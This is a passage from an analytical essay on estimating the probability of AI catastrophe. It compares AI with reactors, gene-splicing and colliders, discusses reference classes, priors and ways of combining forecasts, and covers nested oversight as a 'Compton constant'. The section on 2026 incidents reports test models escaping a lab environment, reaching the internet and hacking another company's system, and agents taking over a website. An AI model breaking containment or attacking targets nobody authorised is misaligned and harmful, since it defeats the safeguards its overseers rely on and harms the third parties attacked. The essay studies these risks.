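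Self-selection may matter more than money. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear it too. The effect is probably stronger among people who chose to work on safety. Nuclear engineering presumably had the opposite effect, since few people who feared reactors would have trained to build them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasting also attracts people who worry about AI, though the superforecasters' low median estimate suggests that this selection had little effect on them.

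### A letter from 1974 and a letter from 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, creating "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The site listed 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the number later passed 1,200.

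The obvious precedent for AI is Paul Berg's 1974 letter asking for a pause on some gene-splicing experiments. In both cases, insiders raised the alarm about their own field before a disaster, but didn't give a probability. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, cites Asilomar as a case where scientists solved the kind of problem AI companies now face, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does.

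But the two groups asked for very different things. Berg's group asked scientists everywhere to immediately postpone two specific kinds of experiment. The AI employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Signing did not commit anyone to stop anything. Berg's letter could work through voluntary restraint because a fairly small number of laboratories had the technique and their scientists mostly competed for discoveries. Homeland Security Newswire argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, citing Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

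The large number of signatures is also weaker evidence about the danger than it seems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that its wording let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or an immediate slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found disagreement in the signatories' comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The Asilomar vote had a similar weakness, because some participants supported the rules for legal or political reasons.

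A few signatories compared AI with nuclear physics. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI systems that build better AI systems to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". The comparison concerns how fast a process can grow once each step triggers more than one further step. It doesn't provide a probability, and neither does the record of reactor accidents, because core melts usually come from leftover heat after the chain reaction has stopped.

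Biologists eventually tested Berg's main fear by feeding mice bacteria that carried tumour-virus genes. AI companies can also test for abilities that people fear, such as breaking into computer systems. During one such test in July 2026, the models broke out of the test environment.

### Were the incidents of 2026 precursors?

*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system. OpenAI said the models were extremely focused on solving the test and had concluded that the other company might have the solutions. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a public website.

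Amodei said the July agents acted like a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He also warned that within a year a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. This is one of the few insider warnings with a near deadline, but it will be hard to score unless someone defines a test for "could be capable".

Whether these events count as precursors depends on which accident we mean. The July incident was itself an unauthorised cyberattack by AI agents, on a limited scale, but it was at most a distant precursor to a permanent loss of control. A barrier failed and a system used forbidden means to reach its goal. For a permanent loss of control, the system would also have had to keep going when people tried to stop it, and defeat their attempts. The incident is better evidence about those later steps than a mathematics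 score would be, because it concerns what a system does when a safeguard is in its way.

Nuclear engineers could turn precursors into an accident rate because they had failure rates for the remaining safeguards, such as pumps and generators. Nobody has comparable rates for the barriers between a hacking incident and a global catastrophe, so a similar estimate for AI would depend on a guess about those barriers. Ten incidents like July's in a year would imply a yearly risk of about 1% if each had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, but 0.001% if each had a one in a million chance.

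To interpret a count of incidents, outsiders would also have to know how many tests ran without trouble and whether every company reports its incidents equally well. Otherwise, a company that investigates its models carefully could look worse than a careless rival, as American reactors perhaps did compared with foreign ones.

The July incident can't test Hubinger and Williams's forecasts, because it was already public when they gave them in September. Anyone who raises their risk estimate because of the incident, and again because insiders are alarmed, may be counting the same evidence twice.

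The incident may justify changing one's mind a little without settling the larger dispute. Suppose two people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% and 0.38%, and both think such an event is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Their estimates should then rise to 5.8% and 0.76%, which still differ by a factor of nearly eight.

### Which past events should count?

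Several writers have looked for a better reference class than two or three famous technologies. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects a wide range of reference classes for *superhuman AGI*, a general-purpose AI more capable than people. The table shows its estimates of the chance of extinction over the first 50 years.

| Reference class | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
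|---|---|---|
| Species facing a newly arrived, more capable species | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems up to that time | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.056% | 0.005% |

His starting estimate of extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he interpreted and combined these classes. For example, the ordinary weighted average across all the classes was 3.75%, while a geometric average, which gives low values more influence, was 0.03%. He also estimated that superhuman AGI would control between 5% and 60% of humanity's current resources, so on his figures people are more likely to lose a large share of control than to die out.

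The figure in the first row depends heavily on which species one counts. About half of large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the others has wiped out another species. The figure falls to 6.25% when averaged over all eight, and to 0.11% when averaged over some 450 species of primate. He gives this class the most weight because many arguments about AI depend on intelligence itself. However, people design AI systems, whereas the animals that died out had no part in designing humans.

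He thought the record of AI incidents was uninformative about extinction. At most a few dozen incidents had involved AI systems killing people, and fitting a curve to them produced the absurd result that extinction was more likely in a single year than from all AI companies since 1982. The incidents of 2026 are more serious, but a curve fitted to a handful of hacking cases would be no more reliable.

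In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt started from deaths instead of inventions. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within ten years, or about one every 50 years. Events became rarer in a regular pattern as death tolls rose, and those that killed 10% seemed to occur about once in 500 years. This gives a 5% chance of an event that deadly in the next 25 years, from all causes.

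Every event on Steinhardt's list was an epidemic, a war or a famine. No technology was the direct cause, so he argues that newness alone can't raise the estimate much. He looked for what the causes of these disasters have in common, and found that they start out on a global scale, copy themselves, or involve coordinated groups seeking power. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt to new data and perhaps learn to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. Steinhardt therefore expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the historical rate of 5%. That addition is twice the historical rate, and it rests on his judgment about the mechanism rather than on the historical record. His reasoning suggests that a microbe is a better comparison for AI than a nuclear reactor.

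### Is there any suitable class?

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons can produce a usable number. They accept that every reference class involves some judgment, but think the choice matters far more for AI. Car insurers might get answers that differ by 20% depending on which drivers they count, while the answers for AI differ by factors of thousands. Neither the extinction of the mammoths nor the Industrial Revolution can show whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

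They also doubt that a good track record could justify trusting the forecasters. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who knows it too but never says less than 1%. By their calculation, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

Freitas-Groff had already answered a version of this criticism, which people call "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps responding with its own favourite class. He replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison someone must accept to reach a high or low estimate. It is useful to know that getting a very high estimate from his list requires comparing AI to the arrival of humans, even if the estimate itself is not useful.

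The deeper disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic government should not impose burdensome limits, such as restrictions on freely downloadable AI models, because of a probability it can't explain to the people who would bear them. Critics of the collider reviews held that the people running the machine had to show that the risk to everyone else was acceptably low. Both positions are reasonable, and no forecast can decide between them. But a government that waits for a justified probability is also making a choice, and any resulting harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

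In *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, Jonah Sinick examined a claim from a draft paper on AI that Rasmussen's team had correctly predicted details of the accident at Three Mile Island. He concluded that the team's study had little relevance to whether people can know what to do about AI, because many people were already worried about reactors, the subject was highly specialised, and the team had made a huge number of small predictions instead of a few important ones. He thought the study's main lasting value was as a pioneering use of probabilistic risk assessment.

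Sinick is right that nobody could copy Rasmussen's calculation for AI, because AI systems have no list of parts with known failure rates. But he was asking about planning for a distant technology, and the study is more useful as evidence of how insiders go wrong. Even for that purpose, people disagree about which cases belong in the reference class. Sinick suggested that Chernobyl might show that Three Mile Island was not a fluke, provided the two accidents had the same causes, and readers replied that the causes were completely different.

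### How the count decides the answer

Freitas-Groff's calculation for earlier inventions is simple enough to repeat. It starts with a standard assumption called a *Jeffreys prior*, written Beta(0.5, 0.5), which works as if one had already seen half a catastrophe and half a safe outcome. If *n* threatening inventions have caused no catastrophe, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

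The second column of this table gives the approximate number of inventions implied by his results, except in the first row.

| What one counts | Number of inventions | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors, gene-splicing and colliders | 3 | 12.5% |
| Past inventions, judging by how many new ones look dangerous today | About 7 | 6.3% |
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | About 9 | 5% |
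| Every individual invention that seemed threatening | About 80 | 0.6% |

Every row uses the same evidence, that no invention has caused extinction. Only the number of inventions counted differs, and that changes the estimate by a factor of 20. Counting about 16 threatening inventions would give the experts' 3%, and counting about 131 would give the superforecasters' 0.38%. Either side could defend its figure by choosing a suitable list.

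Freitas-Groff counted an invention as threatening if he could construct a story in which it led to something like extinction. He made that judgment long after the fact, and a looser standard would lower the estimate. Nobody seems to have proposed a plausible way for trains to end humanity, though doctors did worry that railway travel could drive passengers mad. Adding railways to the list would therefore make AI look safer without providing any evidence about it, even though people sometimes liken fear of AI to the old fear of trains and electricity.

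The estimate depends as much on the definition of catastrophe as on the list of technologies. If an accident on the scale of Chernobyl counts, one of the three famous technologies has already had a catastrophe, and the same method gives (1 + 0.5) / (3 + 1), or 37.5%. With so few cases, the estimate also depends heavily on the starting assumption. A flat prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely, would raise the estimate for three technologies with no catastrophes from 12.5% to 20%.

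Three safe cases rule out only very high rates of catastrophe. Even if each feared technology had a 78% chance of causing one, there would be a 1% chance of getting through all three unharmed. Freitas-Groff's longest list makes rates above about 5.5% similarly implausible, if the inventions on it really are comparable. He thinks the averages from this method are probably too high, because they ignore everything else people know, including humanity's long survival. The observation selection effect makes it hard to say how much that survival should count.

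### A Compton constant for AI

Another approach is to calculate the risk from the design of the safeguards, as Rasmussen did. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had earlier worked on the risk of cosmic catastrophes, called on AI companies to do this before they build a superintelligent system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the name *Compton constant* for the resulting probability that such a system escapes human control.

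The name refers to Arthur Compton's supposed limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, a shaky precedent. Tegmark and his students call the story apocryphal and give the limit as 30 in a million. A Guardian article about the proposal, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives one in three million. The magazine article where the story originated gave three in a million, so the versions differ by a factor of up to 90.

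The proposed calculation is for *nested oversight*, in which a weaker AI system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Researchers would measure how often the supervisor succeeds as the gap in ability grows, and extend the trend to future systems. They would also need to know how many times control would be at stake. If the chance of failure is *p* each time and any failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after *N* occasions is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Over 50 occasions, the chance of keeping control is about 60% if *p* is 1%, and about 95% if *p* is 0.1%.

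This formula assumes that the risk is the same on each occasion and independent of the others. The risk would not build up this way if the 1% mainly reflected doubt about whether the method works at all, and the risk on each occasion may rise if later systems are more capable. A shared weakness could also cause every supervisor in the chain to fail at once, as flooding disabled the generators at Fukushima.

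The proposal has merit even if the first results are poor. The Singapore research agenda supports similar work, and engineers analysed reactors more honestly when they had to write down each step. Critics could challenge a particular assumption in a published calculation, as they did with Rasmussen's. But a precise estimate can still be unreliable, as when General Electric put the chance of a failed shutdown at one in 400 trillion. A company that wants to release a product should not be the only one to calculate its Compton constant. The result would also still omit the chance that the whole argument is wrong.

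### Choosing between 3% and 0.38%

Someone who has to act may want to combine the estimates that AI experts and superforecasters gave in 2022 for extinction by 2100. The examples here only show the results of different rules for combining them and are not new estimates of the risk.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.7% |
| Three-to-one weights for the experts | 2.3% |
| Three-to-one weights for the superforecasters | 1.0% |
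| Average of the log-odds | 1.1% |
| Superforecasters' figure multiplied by 5 to 10 | 1.9% to 3.8% |

The fourth rule averages the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 3% means odds of about 1 to 32, and 0.38% means about 1 to 262. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1 to 92, or 1.1%. Freitas-Groff used this kind of average for his reference classes. In this average, a move from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as one from 1% to 10%, whereas an ordinary average depends mostly on the higher estimate.

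Experts made better forecasts of AI progress, but the tournament found no sign that this skill carries over to extinction, which weakens the case for giving them three-to-one weights. The first four rules all give between 1.0% and 2.3%, a much smaller range than the original disagreement, so the choice among them matters less than one might expect.

That agreement is partly illusory, because the two medians don't show how widely estimates varied within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. So at least a quarter of the experts were less worried than the typical superforecaster. Averaging the two groups' upper quartiles, 12% and 1%, would give 6.5%.

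The last rule in the table applies a correction taken directly from history. The worldwide counts of core melts up to 2011 and 2012 suggest that Rasmussen's central estimate was five to ten times too low. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by the same factor gives 1.9% to 3.8%. That range happens to include the experts' figure, but this doesn't confirm that the experts were right.

There is little reason to think the correction transfers. Rasmussen's team were insiders estimating how often a well-understood machine would break, whereas the superforecasters are generalists estimating something that has never happened. If the lesson is that insiders are too optimistic, it applies to the people who build AI, and many of them already give much higher figures. The same correction would also raise the experts' 3% to between 15% and 30%. The reactor record gives no reason to correct one group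 and not the other.

The size of the correction is just as arbitrary. Managers at NASA were too optimistic by a factor of about 1,000, so correcting for the same error here would turn 0.38% into an impossible 380%. The biologists who feared an epidemic from K-12 were probably too pessimistic, so correcting for their error would make the estimate smaller. Anyone who picks the multiplier after seeing these results can get almost any answer.
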